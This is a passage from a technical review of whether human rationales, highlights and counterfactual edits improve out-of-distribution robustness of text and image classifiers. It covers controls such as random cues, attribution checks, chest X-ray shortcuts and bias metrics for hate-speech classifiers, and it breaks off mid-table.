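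Highlights may also strengthen a shortcut in the inference data, the tendency of models to treat words shared by the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. Katakkar and colleagues measured this overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two together. Over all words, it averaged 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction. Over highlighted words only, the gap was wider, at 0.30 and 0.09.

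Highlights may still help with inference if models use them differently. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used highlights to guide attention and found significant gains on MNLI. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that this different use may explain the disagreement, but they did not test it.

### Three kinds of test

Joshi and colleagues built ER-TEST to measure explanation regularization on new data in three ways:

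- **Unseen datasets** cover the same task but come from another source.
- **Contrast sets** contain real test examples along with small edits, most of which change the label. The main score is consistency, the share of examples for which the model gets both the original and all its edited versions right.
- **Functional tests** use sentences written from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

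They trained BigBird, a small language model for long texts, on SST (short extracts from film reviews) and e-SNLI. They tried all 18 combinations of three guided attributions and six ways of scoring the disagreement. The third attribution came from UNIREX, a separate extractor that learns to score the words. The table shows a few of the results, averaged over three runs. It gives accuracy for reviews and macro F1 for inference, both in per cent.

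| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

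The second row is the fairest summary for sentiment, because Joshi and colleagues later singled out that combination for its score on SST development data. It gained between 1.3 and 5.7 points on the three unseen review datasets. The order loss gave the table's best result on MNLI but made the review classifiers perform worse than those trained without highlights. SST scores did little to predict these differences, since they ranged only from 93.9% to 94.4%.

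Some of these differences may be due to chance. The unguided model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over its three runs. With 72 comparisons on unseen data (18 combinations on each of four datasets), a 5% significance threshold would produce three or four apparent improvements even if highlights had no effect. The gain on MNLI needs particular caution because the unguided model's macro F1 was only 46.2, whereas another unguided model trained on e-SNLI, described below, scored 74.8.

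The combination in the second row raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5% on edited film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on edited inference pairs. In the functional tests, guiding input-times-gradient scores mostly reduced failures, guiding attention had mixed effects, and the UNIREX models failed more often than the unguided model.

### A word list did as well as highlights

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the highlights with two published lists of sentiment words, marking every occurrence of a listed word as evidence. With the combination from the second row, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, practically the same as with human highlights. Most of the benefit on these reviews therefore doesn't require anyone to read each text and explain its label. In the functional tests, however, most of the models trained with the lists failed more often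 than the unguided model.

Partial annotation gave erratic results. Accuracy on long film reviews was 89.8% without highlights and 95.5% with highlights on all the training texts. With highlights on a random 5%, 15% and 50% of the texts, it was 92.4%, 86.2% and 89.8%. There is no obvious reason why highlighting 15% of the texts should be worse than highlighting none, so that result is probably noise. Highlighting the 5% of texts on which the unguided model's attributions were least concentrated gave 96.5%, but that advantage shrank when more texts were selected in the same way.

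Joshi and colleagues' last experiment is unusual in comparing highlights and labels at equal annotation time. It started with 1,000 labelled texts. Crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a new text, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers conclude from results on the unseen datasets that 30 minutes of highlighting did about as well as 24 hours of labelling. This sounds remarkable, since workers can highlight only 16 texts in 30 minutes but can label 615 in 24 hours.

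The contrast set results suggest that 30 minutes of highlighting matched 24 hours of labelling because neither helped. Consistency was 71.8% at the start, 72.2% after the highlighting and 71.6% after the labelling. After 48 hours it was 73.4% with highlights, 77.1% with labels and 78.7% with both. Adding four labels seemed to lower it by almost four points, which shows how noisy the measurements are. For a developer with 48 hours of annotators' time, the results give more reason to collect labels than highlights alone.

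### Better highlights without better accuracy

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained an extractor and a classifier together. The extractor scores every word and keeps a fixed share of them. This selection step has no gradient, so the method estimates one from how the selection changes when it shifts the scores slightly. The added losses favor selections that match human highlights, are enough to support the label, and lower the classifier's confidence when removed.

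The method made the model's highlights much more like people's, even on new text. The F1 between the two rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, and from 0.20 to 0.62 on 50 MNLI pairs that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini annotated themselves. But accuracy fell slightly, from 74.7% to 74.1% on MNLI and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS, a test for shortcuts such as shared words. It rose only on the 50 annotated pairs, from 76% to 78%, which is one more correct answer. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report better accuracy on out-of-distribution data in their abstract, but this comparison doesn't support that.

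Kamp and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks and models. They made 14 tasks from six datasets and guided the last-layer attention of four models with 110 to 160 million parameters, running each setting three times:

| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Tasks where the gain was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

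The last column counts gains whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. These counts are rough because each interval comes from only three runs. Even so, only 10 of the 56 combinations improved consistently, and the task alone did not determine which ones.

Most of these tests used data from the same source as the training data. The exception was a dataset in which the model has to recognize arguments in sentences about controversial topics, such as the minimum wage. On topics absent from training, guidance raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to 0.79, close to its 0.81 on familiar topics. The other three models got slightly worse on average, so testing only BERT would have made the method look much better than it was. Ferreira and colleagues also found that guidance does not reliably help outside the training domain.

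### Human edits against ordinary data

Edits worked best in sentiment classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that classifiers trained on a mix of original and edited examples beat those trained on the same total number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons on data from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on the corresponding inference edits. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: 8,300 originals and edits combined, 8,300 ordinary examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew five different samples of ordinary examples and trained on each set 20 times with different settings and seeds. On MNLI, models trained with the edits did better than those trained on the originals alone but no better than those trained on ordinary examples, so the edits helped only by adding more data.

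One test of negation adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it contains a word that models associate with contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on this test when thousands of edited examples were added to the 1,700 originals it was trained on. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, and experiments by Joshi and He later supported this.

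Edited data also contain less variety, because each edit repeats most of its original. The 8,300 ordinary examples contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, while the set with edits contained 42,500. Lower variety can't be the whole explanation, since edited film reviews also repeat their originals and still helped. Sentiment edits probably work better because, as Fan and colleagues argued, one edit covers more of the evidence in sentiment tasks than in inference tasks.

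The sentiment comparison did not account for annotation time. A review and its edit take annotators about six times as long as a label alone, so the 1,700 pairs took about as long as labelling 10,200 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues compared them with only 3,400 reviews, and a classifier trained on 10,200 might have closed the gap. In inference, writing a new example takes about as much work as editing one, so the comparison by Huang and colleagues is roughly fair on work as well as size. They were following up a study of yes-or-no reading questions by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, which also found no advantage for edits when size and cost were equal.

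### Edits written by language models

Language models write edits so cheaply that cost hardly matters. Quality then becomes the main issue, and it has several parts.

One factor in performance on new data is the variety of the edits. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) used language models with 6 to 20 billion parameters to add edited examples to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They trained RoBERTa on the result and tested it on six other question-answering datasets. Performance on those datasets improved with every editing model, and more varied edits went with larger improvements. However, the edits were hardly minimal. The procedure found a different passage and wrote a new question and answer for it, which is close to adding tens of thousands of new examples. The result fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that variety matters more than pairing originals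 with edits.

Another factor is whether the edit changes the correct label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit texts in six languages, then added the edits to the training data of a multilingual version of BERT. The tasks were natural language inference and sorting sentences by topic, and the ordinary training examples were either all in English or in all six languages, giving 12 comparisons per language. English accuracy rose in ten of the 12, by up to 4 points, while Swahili accuracy fell in ten, by up to 8 points.

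The largest changes are less certain than they look. In the topic task with training examples in six languages, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/99, which implies a test set of 99 sentences, so the 8-point fall in Swahili means eight more mistakes. Still, the direction of the changes is hard to dismiss, because the models trained with edits had more data than the baseline, which should have helped them.

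Wang and colleagues blame faulty edits, in which the language model sometimes returned the original text unchanged and sometimes answered in the wrong language. When an unchanged text is given a new label, the classifier sees the same words with two conflicting labels. Removing both kinds of error improved performance overall, though not equally in every language.

Edits are usually judged by how often they flip the classifier's prediction, but this did not predict their value for training. The edits flipped the prediction for 73% to 92% of the topic sentences but only 34% to 51% of the inference pairs. In training with all six languages, however, the inference edits helped more reliably. They improved accuracy in four languages with every editing model, though results were mixed in Hindi and accuracy always fell in Swahili. Many of the topic edits changed the prediction without changing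 the correct topic. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write edits that flip the models' own predictions more often, with an average relative improvement of 12.55%, but flipping more predictions does not necessarily make the edits better training data.

One response is to filter the edits strictly. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first looked for word pairs that strongly predict a label. For instance, "Nobody is" occurred in 1,784 hypotheses in the SNLI training data, all labelled as contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises so that the same hypotheses got different labels, and Román Jaimes kept only the 14,631 edits that every language model on a panel of judges approved. The classifier was a small version of ELECTRA. Each pass through the data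 mixed the edits and their originals with a fresh sample of ordinary examples, to keep the classifier from forgetting the ordinary task.

Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, and accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the 468 test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs, so the classifier may have learned how GPT-5-mini edits premises, just as a model trained on human edits can learn the editors' habits. The gain shows that the procedure breaks the targeted shortcuts, but not that the classifier would do better on sentences from another source.

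### What a fair comparison needs

A developer wants to know whether to spend the next hour of annotation on reasons or on labels. To answer that, both sides of a comparison need the same annotation budget. They also need several runs, because accuracy on new data can vary by several points between seeds. The researchers must choose all settings without looking at the new data, which a developer wouldn't have. Finally, the baseline must use no reasons but get the same care in tuning. The most informative studies compare as follows:

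| Study | Same annotation budget? | Runs per setting | Data used to choose settings | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katakkar and colleagues | No, highlights are extra | 5 | Film reviews set aside from training | Labels only |
| Joshi and colleagues, main tests | No, highlights are extra | 3 | Development data from the training source | Labels only |
| Joshi and colleagues, timed test | Yes | Same settings as the main tests | Settings taken from the main tests | More labels |
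| Kamp and colleagues | No, highlights are extra | 3 | Mostly default settings | Labels only |
| Huang and colleagues | Roughly | 20 | Validation data for each training set | Ordinary examples |

Huang and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions, and they found no benefit from edits. The timed test also comes close, but its results are too noisy to conclude much from.

The studies of highlights also don't establish that the human reasons produce the gains. A gain over a model trained on labels only may come from general smoothing instead. A better baseline is the same method with random highlights, or with a word list like the one that did so well in ER-TEST.

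The classifiers in these experiments are also small by current standards. The largest in the study by Kamp and colleagues has 160 million parameters, while the largest language model Wang and colleagues used to write edits has 70 billion. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations improved larger instruction-following models such as Mistral-7B. But those explanations came from attribution methods rather than people, and the models received them in the prompt rather than during training.

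Among the small models, the stronger one sometimes benefits more and sometimes less. On Yelp, ELECTRA gained more from highlights than BERT. On natural language inference, ELECTRA started far ahead of BERT but lost accuracy, while BERT stayed level. Joshi and He saw a similar pattern with edits for RoBERTa and BERT. A large model that already handles new text well has less to gain from human reasons and could lose accuracy if they are incomplete, but experiments on small encoders can't show how often that happens.

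## Tests of whether the model's evidence has changed

When human highlights improve accuracy on new data, the usual explanation is that the model now relies on the words people marked, but there are at least two others. One is ordinary regularization, a smoothing effect that an extra loss term can have regardless of its content. The other is that the extra term makes training more reliable. If one in five runs without highlights goes badly and no runs with them do, average accuracy rises even though a good run is no better than before.

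If regularization produces the gain, a developer doesn't need to pay annotators for rationales. A model that still uses the old cue will also still fail when that cue changes.

### Inspecting a model with other attributions

Checking whether the model's attributions now fall on the highlighted words provides little evidence if the check uses the same attribution method as the loss, because training directly targeted those scores. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also inspected their models with attribution methods that the loss did not use. If a model relies more on the highlighted words, its attributions under those methods should also shift toward them.

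They fine-tuned BigBird on 6,920 short film-review extracts from SST-2, with highlights that a program derived from people's ratings of individual phrases. They guided last-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient toward these highlights, and trained each version with 15 random seeds. To inspect the models, they also used ALTI and DecompX, which estimate each input word's contribution to the model's internal representations and track it through the layers. Both are too slow to use in training.

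The table shows plausibility on SST-2 development data. The score is the percentage chance that a highlighted word gets a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one, so random attributions would score 50. "Forced" models were trained with a stricter method described below.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
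| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Input-times-gradient forced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Guiding attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6. The ALTI score rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because ALTI is partly built from attention, and the other three scores changed by at most 0.3. Ferreira and colleagues also compared how the unguided attributions ranked the words before and after guidance. The rankings agreed about as well as those of two unguided models that differed only in their random seeds.

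Yet the guided models did slightly better on new data. This table shows mean macro F1, where "Movies" is the set of long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues began:

| Training | SST-2 | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention guided | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout guided | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
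| Input-times-gradient guided | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention forced | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout forced | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input-times-gradient forced | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

With attention guidance, only the gain on Yelp is clearly larger than the noise between runs. Guiding rollout improved F1 on new data almost as much as guiding attention did, but it hardly changed any attribution, including rollout itself. The gain from guiding rollout therefore probably did not come from a shift towards the highlighted words.

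Part of the gain from attention guidance comes from having fewer bad runs. With guidance, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 points to 2.4 on Movies and from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one merit of guidance is that training less often produces a model that generalizes poorly.

### How the old evidence stays in use

A model can satisfy a loss on last-layer attention and still rely on the same evidence as before, because the lower layers have already mixed information about "Muslims" into the position of "vermin". Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility layer by layer and found that attention guidance had raised it only in the top layer.

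Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way. Let hₗ be the internal representations in layer l, and let ρ be the rule that computes the rollout scores aₗ from hₗ, hₗ₋₁ and the scores one layer down. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is

∂aₗ/∂θ = (∂ρ/∂hₗ)(∂hₗ/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂hₗ₋₁)(∂hₗ₋₁/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂aₗ₋₁)(∂aₗ₋₁/∂θ)

The last term repeats the whole calculation one layer down. A loss on last-layer attention lacks this term, so it doesn't penalize mixing in the lower layers, though it can affect them.

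Ordinary guided training mostly failed to minimise the rollout loss, which ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that Ferreira and colleagues reached by training on that loss alone. For attention, the corresponding losses were 0.040 and 0.030. The researchers had chosen the weight λ by its effect on the classification loss, which favours weak guidance. Larger values of λ lowered the rollout loss but raised the classification loss.

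### Forcing the whole model to match

The forced models had to keep the explanation loss close to its lowest reachable value. Forcing attention still had little effect on most other attributions. Forcing rollout raised all of them, including DecompX, which went from 57.5 to 81.3. The forced models relied more on the highlighted words but were less accurate on every dataset. The worst result was for input-times-gradient on Movies, where F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8.

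These results do not show that relying on the right words makes a classifier less robust. The rollout-forced models lost 3.3 points on SST-2 and 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other datasets, so they became worse in general rather than especially fragile. The large drop on Movies is also unusual, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some runs must have done far worse than others. The match with human highlights barely carried over to those reviews, which average 786 tokens, compared with about 25 in SST-2. Forcing input-times-gradient raised its plausibility by 31 points on SST-2 but by only 3.5 on Movies, so the model lost the most accuracy on reviews where its attributions had hardly moved towards the evidence.

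Plausibility does not help in choosing a model either. Across the runs, plausibility did not predict F1 on new data, whether it was measured on SST-2 or on the new data. F1 on SST-2 did not predict it either. All these results come from one pretrained model and one task, though Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently.

### Attributions can also miss a real change

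An attribution that played no part in training is a better witness than the guided one, but it can be wrong too. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, ran the same kind of inspection on Decoy MNIST, the digit pictures with a planted grey square. They measured how much of the square each attribution marked as important:

| Training | Test accuracy | Square marked by input gradients | Square marked by LIME |
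|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 23.1% | 59.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Corrected examples added to the data | 98.9% | 7.3% | 36.9% |
| HINT, which rewards attributions on the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 53.8% |

Judging by LIME, the network trained with the penalty still used the square. But its test accuracy was the same as that of a network trained on pictures without squares, which would be very unlikely if random squares were still influencing its answers. HINT is an even stranger case, because accuracy recovered while both attributions stayed almost where they were. (On a similar task with pictures of clothing, HINT didn't improve accuracy at all.)

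Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks to match several attributions at once. This lowered most of the scores, but the LIME score never fell below 27.9%, which they say casts doubt on the reliability of the attribution methods. When the shortcut is known, as it is here, changing it and seeing whether the predictions change gives better evidence than any attribution.

### Random cues gave the same gain

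Another control keeps the explanation loss but replaces the human reasons with nonsense. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) applied this control to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture and usually be right. The VQA-CP test changes which answers are common for each type of question between training and testing, so these guesses fail.

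HINT and a related method, SCR, make a model's answers more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. Both had improved accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that the irrelevant regions counted as relevant, and then with random scores:

| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
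| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn at every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human cues made no difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss worked by making the models rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to about 75% on the training data, and from 64.4% to 61.3% on the ordinary VQA test, where the common answers are the same as in training.

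If that is right, a much simpler method should also work. They added a second loss term that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one. For the correct answer with score p, the two terms add up to −ln p − ln(1 − p). This sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so raising the score any further increases the loss. Applying the second term to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP without any annotations.

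The relevant cues had some influence on which regions the models used. But even with HINT, the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time, and with SCR the figure was 20%.

### Better cues, better tests

In response to this challenge, Ying and colleagues ran their own method with both real and random highlights. The method combines four uses of a highlight. The table shows accuracy on test data with changed answer frequencies. In the second row, the model learned to answer from randomly chosen regions, so it needed no annotations.

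| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| All four objectives, real highlights | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| All four objectives, random highlights | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Regularization can't explain this gain, since the same losses with random highlights made the models worse than training on labels only. The content of the highlights therefore mattered, but it mattered least in VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets where people showed which parts of a picture they needed. The gain over the annotation-free method there was 1.9 points. The highlights in CLEVR-XAI and GQA are close to perfect because they come from the same records that generated the questions.

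The results for attributions again differed from those for accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, the full method improved accuracy by 7 points, but plausibility (here a rank correlation, multiplied by 100) fell from 28.8 to 22.7. For individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that plausibility was associated with correctness only when the attribution was also faithful. Among the most faithful attributions, about 90% of answers were correct when the attribution closely matched the highlight, and about 12% when it matched worst. Among unfaithful attributions, plausibility made essentially no difference to correctness.

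Researchers also tested behaviour directly, for example by checking whether a model could answer from the highlighted regions alone. Guidance improved most scores on these tests. But combining the scores with accuracy on ordinary test data predicted which models would do well on the changed data no better than accuracy alone.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that most earlier experiments gave the methods bad cues. These models receive a list of objects detected by another program, rather than the picture itself, and that program makes many mistakes. In GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects correctly described. Researchers had also matched highlights to objects by location only, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. Fewer than half of those objects had the right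 content.

To see what the methods could do under proper conditions, Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and matched highlights by content as well as location. They tested on questions with changed answer frequencies for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on the same objects without cues:

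| Method | Usual training cues | Corrected training cues |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Ying and colleagues | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| Attention guidance | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |

Keeping the corrected objects but going back to matching by location shrank all four gains, for example from 6.3 to 3.9 points for the method of Ying and colleagues. Only the accuracy of the cues differed, not the loss function, so this is good evidence that the models learned something from the cues' content. But the corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Its pictures have labels for only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, so many relevant objects could not be checked or added.

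This reply shows that good cues can help, but it doesn't show that they caused the original gains on VQA-CP, because random cues had produced equal gains.

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) showed that the tests themselves were also flawed. On four common out-of-distribution tests, models answered between 28% and 40% of all questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, so better accuracy on such a test is little indication of what evidence a model uses. Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog or a bird, so that the correct answer also changes. UpDn, a standard model, scored only 16% on this test. After training on inputs with the missing objects filled in, it scored 64%, without any explanation loss. In this case, supplying the missing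 objects worked better than training the model where to look.

### Chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected better attributions and better generalization to go together, and built two medical tasks to confirm it. The first was to recognize an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital dataset and 10% from another, and in the test these proportions were reversed. The second was to recognize pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back.

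They trained each model with 10 seeds. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the area that the two cover together, with importance measured by input gradients:

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
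| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff trains the network to represent a picture the same way whether or not the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. Like the method of Ross and colleagues, GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, but it takes the gradients of the difference between the two classes' scores.

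On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, while the overlap between its attributions and the mask fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the heart task, shuffling the background gave the best AUC but slightly lower overlap than training on labels alone. But overlap and AUC rose together in a synthetic task with a small planted shape, so experiments with such shortcuts can make attributions look more trustworthy than they are.

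One likely reason is that images from different hospitals differ in more than one part of the picture. A scanner's contrast, for example, affects the lungs as much as the edges, so no mask can exclude it. The colour casts that Dembinsky and colleagues planted likewise remained on the clothing. The heart task also had a crude mask, a circle that cut off the edges of the picture, so a high overlap didn't mean that the model was using the heart. Viviano and colleagues add that their samples were small and the shifts extreme.

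The methods also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to suppress. With patients drawn evenly from both hospitals, ActDiff lowered the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63.

### Which control separates which explanations

Each of these experiments rules out something different:

| Explanations to separate | Control | Result that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization or changed evidence | Random rationales | An equal gain points to regularization |
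| Regularization or fewer bad runs | Random rationales with many seeds | If typical runs improve too, there is more to the gain than fewer bad runs |
| Fewer bad runs or changed evidence | Removal of the shortcut, run by run | If good guided runs lose as much accuracy as good unguided runs, their evidence has not changed |
| Changed evidence or only a changed attribution | Attributions that played no part in training | If only the guided score moves, the evidence has probably not changed |

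Random rationales are the most useful control for anyone deciding whether to pay annotators. However, random rationales lowered accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 3.5 points in the experiments of Ying and colleagues, so the gap between real and random highlights overstates what the real ones add. A similar control works for written explanations. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models to write an explanation after each answer, and models trained on shuffled explanations were less robust than those trained on real ones.

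Tests should also include a comparison with training on more ordinary labels, because a model's attention can shift towards the right words without rationale supervision. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a model had to identify from reports where a cancer began. Adding more labelled reports raised the overlap between the model's word-level attention and the human highlights about as much as adding the highlights themselves.

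Regularization and fewer bad runs are hard to tell apart, because one may cause the other. The evidence for steadier training is also mixed. Kamp and colleagues found that guided models with different seeds did not reliably agree more often on individual texts, though they used only three seeds per setting. If the bad runs are the ones that rely most on a shortcut, avoiding them changes the evidence models use, at least on average. Ferreira and colleagues' results can't establish whether this happens, because attributions alone don't show what the bad runs relied on.

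Removing a known shortcut from the test inputs would show whether the model still depends on it. The edit has to be realistic, such as replacing a whole word, because a model can depend on a cue even if its gradient with respect to that cue is zero at every training point. The edit should also leave the correct label unchanged. Developers of harm classifiers can test at least one known cue, the names of social groups, by swapping one name for another and counting how many predictions change.

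## Hate speech classifiers trained on highlighted words

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that rated "I am straight" 8.5% likely to be toxic and "I am gay" 91.5% likely. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT model that classified a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech. Moderation systems that make such errors remove harmless posts by or about the groups they should protect.

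### Three measures of the fault

Most studies of this problem use three measures from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Each is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They differ in which posts they compare. For Muslims, the comparisons look like this:

| Measure | Toxic post | Harmless post | A low value means |
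|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | "Muslims are vermin" | "My neighbours are Muslims" | The classifier can't separate abuse from harmless talk about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | "You are a worthless idiot" | "My neighbours are Muslims" | Harmless posts about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | "Muslims are vermin" | "The bus was late again" | Abuse of the group scores too low |

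If a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every post that names Muslims, the subgroup AUC stays the same because the order of those posts doesn't change. The BPSN AUC falls and the BNSP AUC rises. A good BNSP AUC may therefore mean only that the name raises the score. None of the three is a false positive rate, which also depends on the cut-off a platform chooses.

Mathew and colleagues count both hateful and offensive posts as toxic, compute each measure for ten communities, and combine the ten values mₛ as

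M = ((1/10) Σₛ mₛ⁻⁵)^(−1/5)

The negative power gives the communities with the lowest scores more influence. If nine communities score 0.85 and one scores 0.60, the ordinary mean is 0.83, but M is 0.79. All the HateXplain results below use this combined value.

### Penalties that need only a word list

The cheapest human reason is a list of words that should not count as evidence. Liu and Avci penalized a network whenever its attributions to the names of social groups differed from zero. Their guided attribution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative input x′ to the real input x:

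aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Penalizing the integrated gradient avoids one weakness of the plain gradient. In the earlier example, the classifier's gradient is zero at every training point, but the hate score still rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between those points. The integrated gradient for the group's name is the difference, 0.76, so the classifier is penalized for the shortcut. However, training took 30 minutes instead of one, or six with a coarser approximation of the integral.

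On template sentences such as "Being gay is wonderful", the penalty nearly eliminated the differences in false positive rates between groups, reducing their sum over all listed terms from 2.77 to 0.01. The effect on real Wikipedia comments was much smaller. Among comments that named a group, the share wrongly flagged fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, and the share of missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%.

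Replacing every listed name with one placeholder made the sentences identical, which reduced the template differences to zero. A classifier can therefore pass this part of the test by ignoring names. The replacement lowered F1 on the whole Wikipedia test set from 0.73 to 0.61, while the penalty raised it to 0.75. But Liu and Avci admit that their classifier also disregards a group's name when someone uses it as an insult.

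Kennedy and colleagues penalized a different attribution, occlusion, which is the change in the hate score when a program masks a word. They also tried a sampled version, in which a language model repeatedly replaces the neighbouring words and the attribution is the average change. Their list had 25 names, taken from the strongest features of a simple linear classifier. They trained BERT on posts from Gab and tested it on held-out Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed names. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so every flag counts as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten runs:

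| Training | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Listed names removed from all texts | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
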